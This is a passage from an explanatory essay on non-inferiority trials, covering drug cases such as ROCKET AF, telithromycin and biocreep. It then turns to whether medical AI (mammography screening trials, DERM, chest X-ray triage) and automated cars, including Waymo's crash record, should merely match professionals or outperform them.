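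That calculation assumes an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count each patient in their randomly assigned group, whatever treatment they actually took. This is the cautious choice in an ordinary trial, because patients who don't take the new drug make it look less effective. But in a non-inferiority trial, those patients make an inferior drug look closer to the standard treatment than it is.

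The traditional answer was a per-protocol analysis, which counts only the patients who took their assigned treatment as planned. But patients don't stop treatment at random. If those who do badly on the new drug stop taking it, leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is. Schumi and Wittes therefore prefer intention-to-treat as the main analysis, and argue that the danger of sloppiness is a reason to run the trial properly. European guidance from 2000 required a drug to pass both analyses. The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft is closer to Schumi and Wittes's view, and says that companies should generally avoid using per-protocol groups by default.

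Missing results raise a similar difficulty. Some statistical methods fill the gaps in both groups from the same distribution, which makes the groups look more alike. The draft says companies should typically avoid these methods for the main analysis. One alternative the FDA suggests is to fill the gaps on the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse. If the drug still passes, the missing results are not the reason it passed.

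Extra medication can also hide a difference between two drugs without anyone making a mistake. Patients on the weaker drug may need more of the extra medication, and if it works, they finish the trial in much the same condition as the other patients. A company could then report that the two drugs performed alike, even though one group needed far more extra medication.

### Warfarin in ROCKET AF

A comparator can also do badly because doctors have trouble using it. Warfarin slows blood clotting, but the dose has to be right. Doctors check the drug's effect with a blood test called the INR and aim for a result between 2 and 3. According to *Impact of Global Geographic Region on Time in Therapeutic Range*, the risk of a stroke caused by a clot increases below 1.8, and the risk of bleeding in the brain rises sharply above 3.5. The usual measure of how well doctors manage warfarin is the percentage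 of time patients spend in the target range.

ROCKET AF compared warfarin with rivaroxaban, a newer blood thinner, in patients with an irregular heartbeat, and found rivaroxaban non-inferior. The patients on warfarin were in the target range less than 60% of the time. In *Rivaroxaban equals warfarin treatment in atrial fibrillation patients at high risk*, a report from the meeting where the investigators presented the results, Jonathan Halperin of Mount Sinai School of Medicine called warfarin's performance surprising, since the figure in SPORTIF V had been 68%. (The report's title also makes the familiar mistake of treating non-inferiority as equality.)

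The objection is that rivaroxaban had an easier opponent than it should have had. To see how much this could matter, take the margin that the FDA used for ximelagatran, a risk ratio of 1.378. The older trials suggested that warfarin would reduce the risk of stroke to no more than 0.527 times the risk on placebo, so a drug that just met the margin would have at most 0.527 × 1.378, or about 0.73 times the placebo risk. If poorly managed warfarin reduced the risk only to 0.7, the same margin would admit a drug with 0.96 times the placebo risk, which is almost useless. (The 0.7 is invented, and nothing suggests that warfarin did so badly in ROCKET AF.)

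Halperin thought that the poorer warfarin control in ROCKET AF might partly reflect its patients' high risk of stroke. Their average score on a standard risk scale was about 3.5, compared with 2.1 in RE-LY, a trial of another new blood thinner. He also warned that differences in design made the two trials hard to compare. If ordinary clinics manage warfarin no better than the ROCKET AF doctors did, the trial is a realistic comparison of the options their patients face. It is a poor guide for a clinic that keeps its patients in the target range most of the time. It is also a weaker basis for concluding how rivaroxaban would compare with a placebo, because that conclusion relies on warfarin's effect in other trials, where doctors may have managed it better.

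### Telithromycin

In February 2000, the manufacturer of telithromycin, an antibiotic sold as Ketek, asked the FDA to approve it for pneumonia, sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis and sore throats. The trials compared it with other antibiotics. Von Eschenbach (2007), then the FDA's commissioner, told Congress that the agency's advisers agreed telithromycin had performed similarly to the other drugs for every use except sore throats. But the advisers were worried about side effects on the liver, heart and eyes, and the FDA asked for more evidence.

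The company then ran Study 3014, which enrolled about 24,000 patients at roughly 1,800 sites. Shortly before the advisers met again in January 2003, FDA inspectors found serious problems with the data from the site with the most patients. The agency does not disclose investigations in progress, so it did not tell the advisers, who voted that the drug was safe and effective. Inspectors later found deficiencies at other sites, and the FDA decided it could not rely on the study because the company's monitoring had missed obvious problems.

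That left the agency without the large controlled safety study it had wanted. It relied on the other trials and on side-effect reports from 36 countries where telithromycin was already on sale, covering an estimated 3.7 million uses. From these reports, the FDA learned that the drug could worsen myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, and it put a warning on the label. But doctors report only some of the side effects they see, and there is no comparison group, so such reports can't show how much more often one antibiotic damages the liver than another. The FDA approved the drug for three uses in April 2004.

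In January 2006, a medical journal was about to publish three cases of serious liver damage in patients who had taken telithromycin, one of whom had died. The FDA added a liver warning that June. In February 2007, it withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis but kept it for pneumonia. In *Questions and Answers on Ketek (telithromycin)* (2007), the FDA told patients with myasthenia gravis not to take the drug. Sanofi-Aventis, which sold the drug, later withdrew it from the American market, according to *Analyzing the Mechanisms Behind Macrolide Antibiotic-Induced Liver Injury*.

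Two weaknesses of non-inferiority trials combined in this case. A trial large enough to compare cure rates is usually much too small to reveal a rare harm. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of seeing no case at all. A drug for a mild illness can also pass without showing any benefit to weigh against even a very small risk of liver failure. In MDedge's *FDA Scraps Two Ketek Indications*, John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, described the two withdrawn uses as "generally nonserious and often self-limited illnesses". When most patients get better anyway, antibiotics can add only a little, so the usual antibiotic margin of 10 to 15 points may be more than the comparator's whole effect.

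The stricter rules that followed also caused problems. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* says they made antibiotic trials larger and more expensive. It attributes the rejection of iclaprim, a drug meant for resistant infections, to the demand for a narrow margin.

### Biocreep

Telithromycin also led members of Congress from both parties to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to examine the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials, as FDAnews' *Ketek Prompts Lawmakers to Question FDA Clinical Trial Protocols* reported. Among other things, GAO looked for biocreep. Suppose that drug A beats placebo, drug B is non-inferior to A, and drug C is non-inferior to B. Each may be slightly worse than the one before, and after enough steps a new drug could be no better than a placebo. GAO's *New Drug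 Approval* (2010) notes that this could happen even if every trial were well designed, because these non-inferiority trials don't include a placebo.

How likely it is depends on the size of the steps. The formula for the chance of passing gives a rough idea. Assume that every trial is large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance, that the margin never changes, and that each drug faces only the last one accepted:

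| True loss at each step | Chance that one such drug passes | Chance that four in a row pass | Total loss after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full margin | 2.5% | 1 in 2.5 million | 4 margins |
| Half the margin | 37% | 1.8% | 2 margins |
| A third of the margin | 58% | 11% | 1.3 margins |
| A quarter of the margin | 68% | 22% | 1 margin |

Large losses of effect almost never pass four successive trials, but small ones can. If the margin is half of the original drug's effect, a total loss of two margins eliminates the effect. The table is pessimistic in assuming that every new drug is worse than the last, since a single better drug could make up for several small losses.

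Poor adherence makes the large steps more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* shows how worse treatments could become the standard of care by modelling a chain of four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, with adherence at 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%. In the table's first row, the chance of four passes in a row would rise from 1 in 2.5 million to about 1 in 12,000 if 10% of the patients in every trial switched drugs.

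The evidence on whether biocreep has happened is mixed. The GAO examined 175 new drug applications submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2009. Of these, 43 included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 drugs on the basis of those trials. Some of the comparators had themselves been approved through comparison with another active drug, which is how biocreep would begin. But the FDA had reviewed nearly all of the comparators and found them suitable, and its officials said that companies would most likely keep using the original comparator unless a newer drug proved superior. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) summarised the result as no evidence of biocreep, and according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design*, the auditors concluded that the FDA had minimised the potential for it.

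This is moderately reassuring about the FDA's procedures but less so about the drugs, because the GAO itself says that without a placebo nobody can determine whether biocreep has occurred.

Other researchers have looked beyond drugs that reached the FDA. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007 to estimate the true effects of new treatments before and after testing. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* examined registered and published trials and reached the conclusion in its title, at least for the average trial. It suggests that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. This conclusion is compatible with the FDA finding, because a regulator that checks every comparator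 may prevent a decline that the margins alone would allow.

*A victim of its own progress* shows that this is still a concern, for drugs that prevent migraine by blocking a molecule called CGRP. Several are on sale with similar but not identical effects, so a company could choose a weaker one as its comparator. The paper recommends basing the margin at least partly on the comparator's placebo-controlled trials, and not only on its result in an earlier comparison with another drug.

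### How often researchers justify their margins

To check for any of these problems, a reader needs to know where the margin came from, and published reports often omit this. Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010), in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, reviewed 232 drug trials. The reports of 97.8% of them gave the margin, but only 45.7% explained how the researchers had set it. The review also found that 34% of the trials had no blinding, so patients or doctors could know who was taking which drug.

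*Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found no explanation for 158 of the 273 margins it reviewed. About 41% of the other 115 drew on evidence from past trials, which is the basis the FDA wants for M1. These were fewer than one in five of all the margins reviewed.

Reporting has improved slowly. A more recent review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found a justification for the margin in about half of the trials, compared with 30% to 45% in earlier studies. Most of these justifications rested on clinical judgement. The review also cites earlier work which found that margins in cardiovascular trials were often larger than the whole benefit treatments had shown in superiority trials.

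It is also hard to confirm that researchers chose the margin before they saw the results. They could prove it by stating the margin when they register the trial, but few do. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 3.0% of trials completed between 2010 and 2015 had a margin in their original registration. The share was 9.2% among trials first posted in 2022 and 2023. Researchers on the other trials may well have set a margin in a private protocol, but outsiders can't check.

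Trials that companies submit to regulators get closer scrutiny. In the 18 approvals the GAO examined, most margins were between 5% and 20%, and 10% was the most common. The FDA disagreed with the margins in three of the applications and looked at the data in other ways before approving the drugs. One was Noxafil, which prevents fungal infections. The FDA thought that the company had not properly justified its margin of 15%, but one trial showed that Noxafil was better than its comparator, and the other showed that it was at most 3% less effective.

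### The defence of non-inferiority trials

Defenders of these trials say most of the criticisms are valid but apply to bad trials. A pass is good evidence that the new drug works if the comparator has a large and consistent effect, the margin is conservative, and the researchers keep patients on their assigned treatments. The trials can also produce clear failures, as ximelagatran's did.

Schumi and Wittes also give the example of a treatment to prevent tuberculosis that is slightly less effective but has a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. If researchers insisted on superiority, they would reject a treatment that many patients would prefer.

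According to Psychiatric News, some of the experts whom the GAO consulted wanted the FDA to emphasize that non-inferiority trials should be a last resort. The case for using these trials is strongest for drugs like warfarin, which have been tested in several placebo-controlled trials with consistent results. It is weakest for conditions like depression, where even a perfectly run trial may be unable to tell an effective drug from a useless one. A company can avoid this problem by showing that its drug is better than the comparator. The European Medicines Agency notes that a finding of superiority is valid without assuming either constancy or assay sensitivity.

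## The case for accepting AI that is no worse than professionals

People who want to hold medical AI to a non-inferiority standard point to a shortage of professionals. Drug companies use the standard for a different reason, when a placebo would be unethical. Health services already tolerate a certain rate of mistakes from doctors. If an AI system makes no more mistakes than doctors do and gives patients their results in minutes instead of weeks, patients are better off. While a hospital waits for a more accurate system, its doctors continue to make mistakes at the same rate and its patients remain on a waiting list.

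In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) make this case for chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. If AI reported the normal ones by itself, radiologists could spend their time on the rest. Human reports contain errors too, so they propose requiring an autonomous system to be non-inferior to the standards the Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays.

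The shortage is just as clear in dermatology. NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024 and a 2021 report that at least ten NHS trusts had no consultant dermatologist. Without an AI system, patients in those areas may face a long wait.

The error rates that health services accept can be high. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists' reports in Denmark identified 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays, while an AI system identified 99.1%. But the AI achieved this by leaning heavily towards classifying X-rays as abnormal, and it recognised only 28% of the normal ones as normal. In breast screening, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites studies in which 20% to 30% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had left highly suspicious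 signs on the previous mammogram.

### ScreenTrustCAD: replacing one radiologist, or both

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could replace one or both of them. In the study, called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because the researchers had all three readings for every woman, they could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have detected.

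The two radiologists would have found 250 cancers. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261, a ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone would have found 246, a ratio of 0.98 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04). The margin was a 15% relative loss, so both AI strategies passed because the lower ends of their intervals were above 0.85.

The 15% came from earlier research, which found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. This gives the argument from tolerated error a specific number. If a health service leaves it to chance which radiologist reads a woman's mammogram, it has little reason to object to an AI system whose sensitivity falls within the same range.

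However, each woman has two readers, and one can catch what the other misses. If two readers each find 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. If one is replaced by a reader whose sensitivity is 15% lower, the pair finds 93.6%, a relative loss of 2.5%. The 80% is invented, and real readers probably miss many of the same cancers, so the true loss would be larger. Still, the study allowed a 15% loss in what the pair found, much more than the loss from having one weak reader. AI with one radiologist would have passed without any margin, but AI alone would have failed a margin of 5%.

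Under "AI alone", radiologists would still have discussed the 3,162 women whose mammograms the AI flagged. No doctor would have looked at the images of the other 52,419 women, or 94%. Recalls would have fallen by 47%, sparing many healthy women a worrying wait. These outcomes are calculated from the paired readings, because radiologists did in fact read every mammogram.

The study also could not show how many cancers all three readers had missed, because only women with a suspicious reading could go on to have a biopsy. It could not later compare cancers that appeared between screenings either, because the paired design put every woman through the same process.

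### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial allowed that comparison because it assigned women to groups at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half had screening with AI support.

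In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the standard group's rate. Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by considering both the number of interval cancers and radiologists' workload. The margin therefore reflects a trade-off between the two, much as the FDA allows a larger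 M2 for a drug with other advantages.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, had already reported how many cancers each group's screening found and how much reading it took. The table puts both sets of results together:

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
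| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the margin of 1.2, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, though it would have failed with a margin of 1.15. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AI-supported screening found more cancers at the time of screening (a ratio of 1.29, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.51) and needed 44.2% fewer readings.

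Finding more cancers can lead to harmful treatment of some that would never have caused harm. MASAI is fairly reassuring on this point because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and the two groups had the same number of low-grade, non-invasive cancers, which cause the most concern about overtreatment. AI-supported screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

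MASAI also shows what a stricter rule could cost. A regulator that demanded proof of fewer interval cancers would have to turn this system down. If the true reduction is the 12% that the trial observed, a new trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. While they waited for that trial, women would go on having the kind of screening that found 262 cancers, when AI-supported screening found 338 in a group of almost the same size. (The regulator could ask for higher sensitivity instead, which MASAI did demonstrate.)

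The AI replaced the second human reading of about 92% of the mammograms. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. They often overruled the AI, recalling women for only 38.9% of the mammograms it flagged as extra high risk. MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI support can do at least about as well as two without it, but it did not test an AI system working alone.

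The trial also used a single AI product with one manufacturer's mammography machines, and most of its radiologists were experienced. The clinics don't record ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the AI worked equally well for all ethnic groups. EDITH, a larger British trial with 660,000 women, won't show whether AI can work alone either, because a human expert will read every image, according to the University of Warwick.

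### When no doctor looks at the image

MASAI gives a hint of what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that radiologists had detected only six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. If nobody had read these, the AI group would have missed six of its 244 detected cancers and needed about two-thirds fewer readings. But the radiologists knew that the scores were low and may have looked less carefully as a result.

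A Spanish team has since tested this approach on 31,301 women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI marked low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, presumably because AI support helped the radiologists find more in the mammograms they read. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about six more women without cancer were recalled for each extra cancer found. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), this was a paired trial in which the same women's mammograms also went through ordinary double reading, so, as in Stockholm, no woman depended on the AI alone.

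*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI read chest X-rays without affecting anyone's care. It labelled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. For patients whose X-rays no radiologist will read, the relevant rate is the one among X-rays the AI labelled normal, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. Judging whether that is no worse than a radiologist would also require the radiologists' miss rate on the same X-rays, and a review of disagreements can't reveal findings that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

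Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) are more confident. Their review of 11 studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, concluded that AI systems are ready to sort chest X-rays on their own. But only two of the studies were prospective, and only one large study, also led by Vasilev, took place under real working conditions. In that study, the AI sorted 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays as normal, and the review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% with no false alarms. The review's figures also imply that 45% of these screening X-rays were abnormal, although it gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. It would be unwise to rely on this result until other researchers repeat it.

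Another study in the review, from India, shows how misleading a low miss rate can be. The AI cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays, and only one in 1,000 of those was abnormal, almost the same rate as in Vasilev's study. Yet the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. So few people in that population had anything wrong that even a poor system could clear nearly everyone and seldom be mistaken.

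Some health services have taken a smaller step. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a clinic in Singapore where, if the AI classifies an X-ray as normal, doctors can act on that result without waiting for the radiologist's report, which follows by the next day. Patients get a faster answer, and a radiologist can still correct a mistake. Nash and colleagues explain that British law still requires a human to sign off each X-ray report, although one company, Oxipit, has European approval for a system that reports normal chest X-rays by itself.

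Skin cancer services in England have gone further with DERM, which NICE cleared for use with or without a professional's review. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises clinics to start with the review and lets them move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run the system.

The evidence that DERM is no worse than dermatologists is much weaker than the evidence from MASAI. In one study, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another, it detected 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. Neither study tested for equivalence. NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and agreed that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. Altman and Bland warned against this mistake of treating a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that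 there is none. The confidence interval for DERM in the first study extended down to 84.7%, so the data are compatible with DERM missing far more cancers than dermatologists do.

The committee also heard an estimate that a professional's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If so, dropping the review would mean missing three more cancers in every hundred. But reviews take up much of the time DERM is meant to save. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed.

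### Who gains and who loses

Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how many patients now go without timely care, and how badly they do. Let p be the harm rate for patients whom professionals see promptly, u the higher rate for those who wait too long, and a the share of patients who wait. If an AI system takes over for everyone, and its harm rate is p + D, total harm falls as long as

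D < a × (u − p).

In another invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 patients wait too long, and 6% of them are harmed. The other 8,000 see a doctor promptly, and 2% of them are harmed. If an AI system treats all 10,000 promptly, total harm falls as long as D is below 0.8 percentage points. With a system that is 0.5 points worse than the doctors, the number of patients harmed falls from 280 to 250.

In that total, 70 fewer patients are harmed among those who used to wait, but 40 more are harmed among those who already had a doctor. The second group lost some safety, without being asked, so that other people could be seen sooner.

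The women in MASAI were in the second position, because they all lived in an area where two radiologists read every mammogram. If the AI had done slightly worse than two radiologists and still passed, these women would have had worse screening, while the benefit would have gone to whichever patients the radiologists saw in the time they saved. The trial's results were good enough that this didn't happen, but the 20% margin would have allowed it.

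The gain in access may also be smaller than promised. DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, and patients it discharges from the urgent pathway may still need a diagnosis. Clinical experts told NICE's committee that many of these patients might simply join the routine waiting list, and they questioned whether dermatologists would have any more time. A regulator could follow the European draft rule for drugs and require the developer to demonstrate the gain first.

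### A separate margin for each group

Supporters of the non-inferiority standard can reply that one margin does not have to cover everyone. In the example, the hospital could use the AI only for the 2,000 patients who would otherwise wait. It would then prevent 70 harms and cause no new ones. For these patients even a wide margin is an improvement, because they are choosing between the AI and a harmful delay. For the other 8,000, the hospital could keep its doctors or insist on a margin close to zero. (Which professional the AI should have to match is a further question.)

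The hospital could also let patients decide. NHS England wants clinics to obtain informed consent before they use DERM, and NICE's committee heard that patients need to know the waiting time and accuracy of each option. Someone facing a three-month wait may reasonably accept a less accurate answer today. But few people seem to want this as a general rule. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

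Testing separate margins takes many patients, because each group needs enough for its own comparison. The MASAI trial needed 100,000 women to test a single margin. In the UK, fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. To include 200 cancers from these groups, a study would need at least 40,000 cancers in all, nearly as many as urgent referrals produce in a year.

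Because of this lack of data, NHS England requires a clinician to check DERM's results for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years in which the NHS is gathering evidence. It has not set a separate numerical standard for these patients. Their results so far look similar to those for other patients, but there are few of them. One of the two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists included no patients with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%.

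The rule is cautious and may well be right for now, because a second reading can still catch cancers that DERM misses. But DERM's manufacturer told NICE that clinicians assess skin lesions less accurately in these patients and more often send them to routine waiting lists. If that is right, the patients whom the present system serves worst, and who already wait longer, are the last to get the faster service.

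Separate margins also depend on the groups staying as they are. Once a cheap AI system is available, a trust without a dermatologist has less reason to hire one, and a trust with several may leave posts empty when people retire. Patients who used to see a specialist promptly would then count as people with poor access, and the wider margin would apply to them too. To prevent this, whoever sets the margins would have to define the groups by the care available before the AI was introduced.

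## The case for requiring AI to be safer than professionals

The demand that AI do better than people, rather than just match them, has gone furthest in automated driving. This is partly because a pedestrian gains nothing from a car that is slightly more dangerous than a human driver, whereas a patient on a long waiting list may be better off with an AI system that is slightly worse than a doctor.

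Supporters want the AI to cause less harm than the people it replaces. They argue that crash statistics are too uncertain to allow any shortfall. They also worry that automated cars will injure people whom human drivers would not have injured, and that it will be harder to hold anyone responsible. They doubt that the public would accept cars that kill as often as human drivers do.

### Positive risk balance

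The best-known rule of this kind comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an expert commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. The commission held that the state should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. This condition is now usually called a positive risk balance.

The rule gives a government that accepts it a reason not to delay automated cars that are safer than human drivers, as well as a reason to keep dangerous ones off the road. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission considered automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers.

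Positive risk balance sets the margin at zero but leaves open how sure the regulator has to be that a car meets it. A car that is 1% safer than human drivers satisfies the rule, although no practical study could show that it does. The rule also compares the car with all human driving, including drunk driving.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim resembles positive risk balance. The first is more demanding because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison.

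An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles, and that dangerous drivers cover the other 10% and crash six times as often per mile. If the careful drivers' crash rate is 1, the average rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

An automated car that matched the average would crash 50% more often than the careful drivers who do most of the driving. To match those drivers, it would have to crash a third less often than average. A car with a crash rate of 1.4 would satisfy positive risk balance but not the British standard.

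The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes the lowest standard the Act allows, equivalence with careful and competent drivers. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way that regulators could measure. It adds that a stricter British rule would go beyond the international one and delay the safety benefits.

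The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to test one, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. Instead, the draft lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Dutch regulators are considering a similar approach, which would define a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

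The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is a little like judging a clot-dissolving drug by whether it reopens arteries, as two of the reteplase trials did. A car might pass every behavioural test and still crash too often in situations that nobody thought to test. The Act requires the government to report on the fleet's performance every year, so the government could discover the problem, but only after people had been hurt.

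The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. When it opened in June, Britain had listed no vehicles as automated under its earlier 2018 law (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the system also cannot rely on modifying itself as it drives. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the British government had expected early 2027. Some countries, including Canada, have to pass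 their own regulations before the rules apply there.

Germany, Britain and the UN agree that an automated car should be safer than the average driver, but none of them has said by how much.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written by Waymo's own researchers, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 56.7 million miles. The British consultation cites its findings that Waymo's taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Of the eleven types of crash, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction compared with human drivers.

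A newer, independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Companies with automated cars had to report almost any contact to the federal government, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver.

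For the human benchmark, they took police-reported crashes from the urban areas around the same four cities, and divided them by federal estimates of the miles people drove there. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 favours Waymo:

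| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Known injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

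Waymo clearly passes a test of superiority on crashes overall. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, its advantage would disappear only if the human crash rate were overstated by a factor of at least 2.5.

A factor of 2.5 is not absurdly large. In its continuing published comparison, Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' IIHS study puts it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police and gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. The IIHS figure has no such adjustments and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. The two comparisons also cover different years and count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and about 76% fewer by the IIHS method.

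Waymo is much safer than human drivers by both methods, but its rate ratio is more than twice as high with the IIHS one. The same proportional increase would make a car that looked 40% safer than human drivers look more than 40% more dangerous. The best argument for demanding more than equal performance is that a confidence interval doesn't cover errors in the benchmark, so a car needs an advantage large enough that such errors wouldn't erase it.

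Critics raise other problems with the comparison:

- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by about as much, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.
- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe", and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar far too low. In testing before release, Waymo uses a model of an alert, unimpaired driver instead. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.
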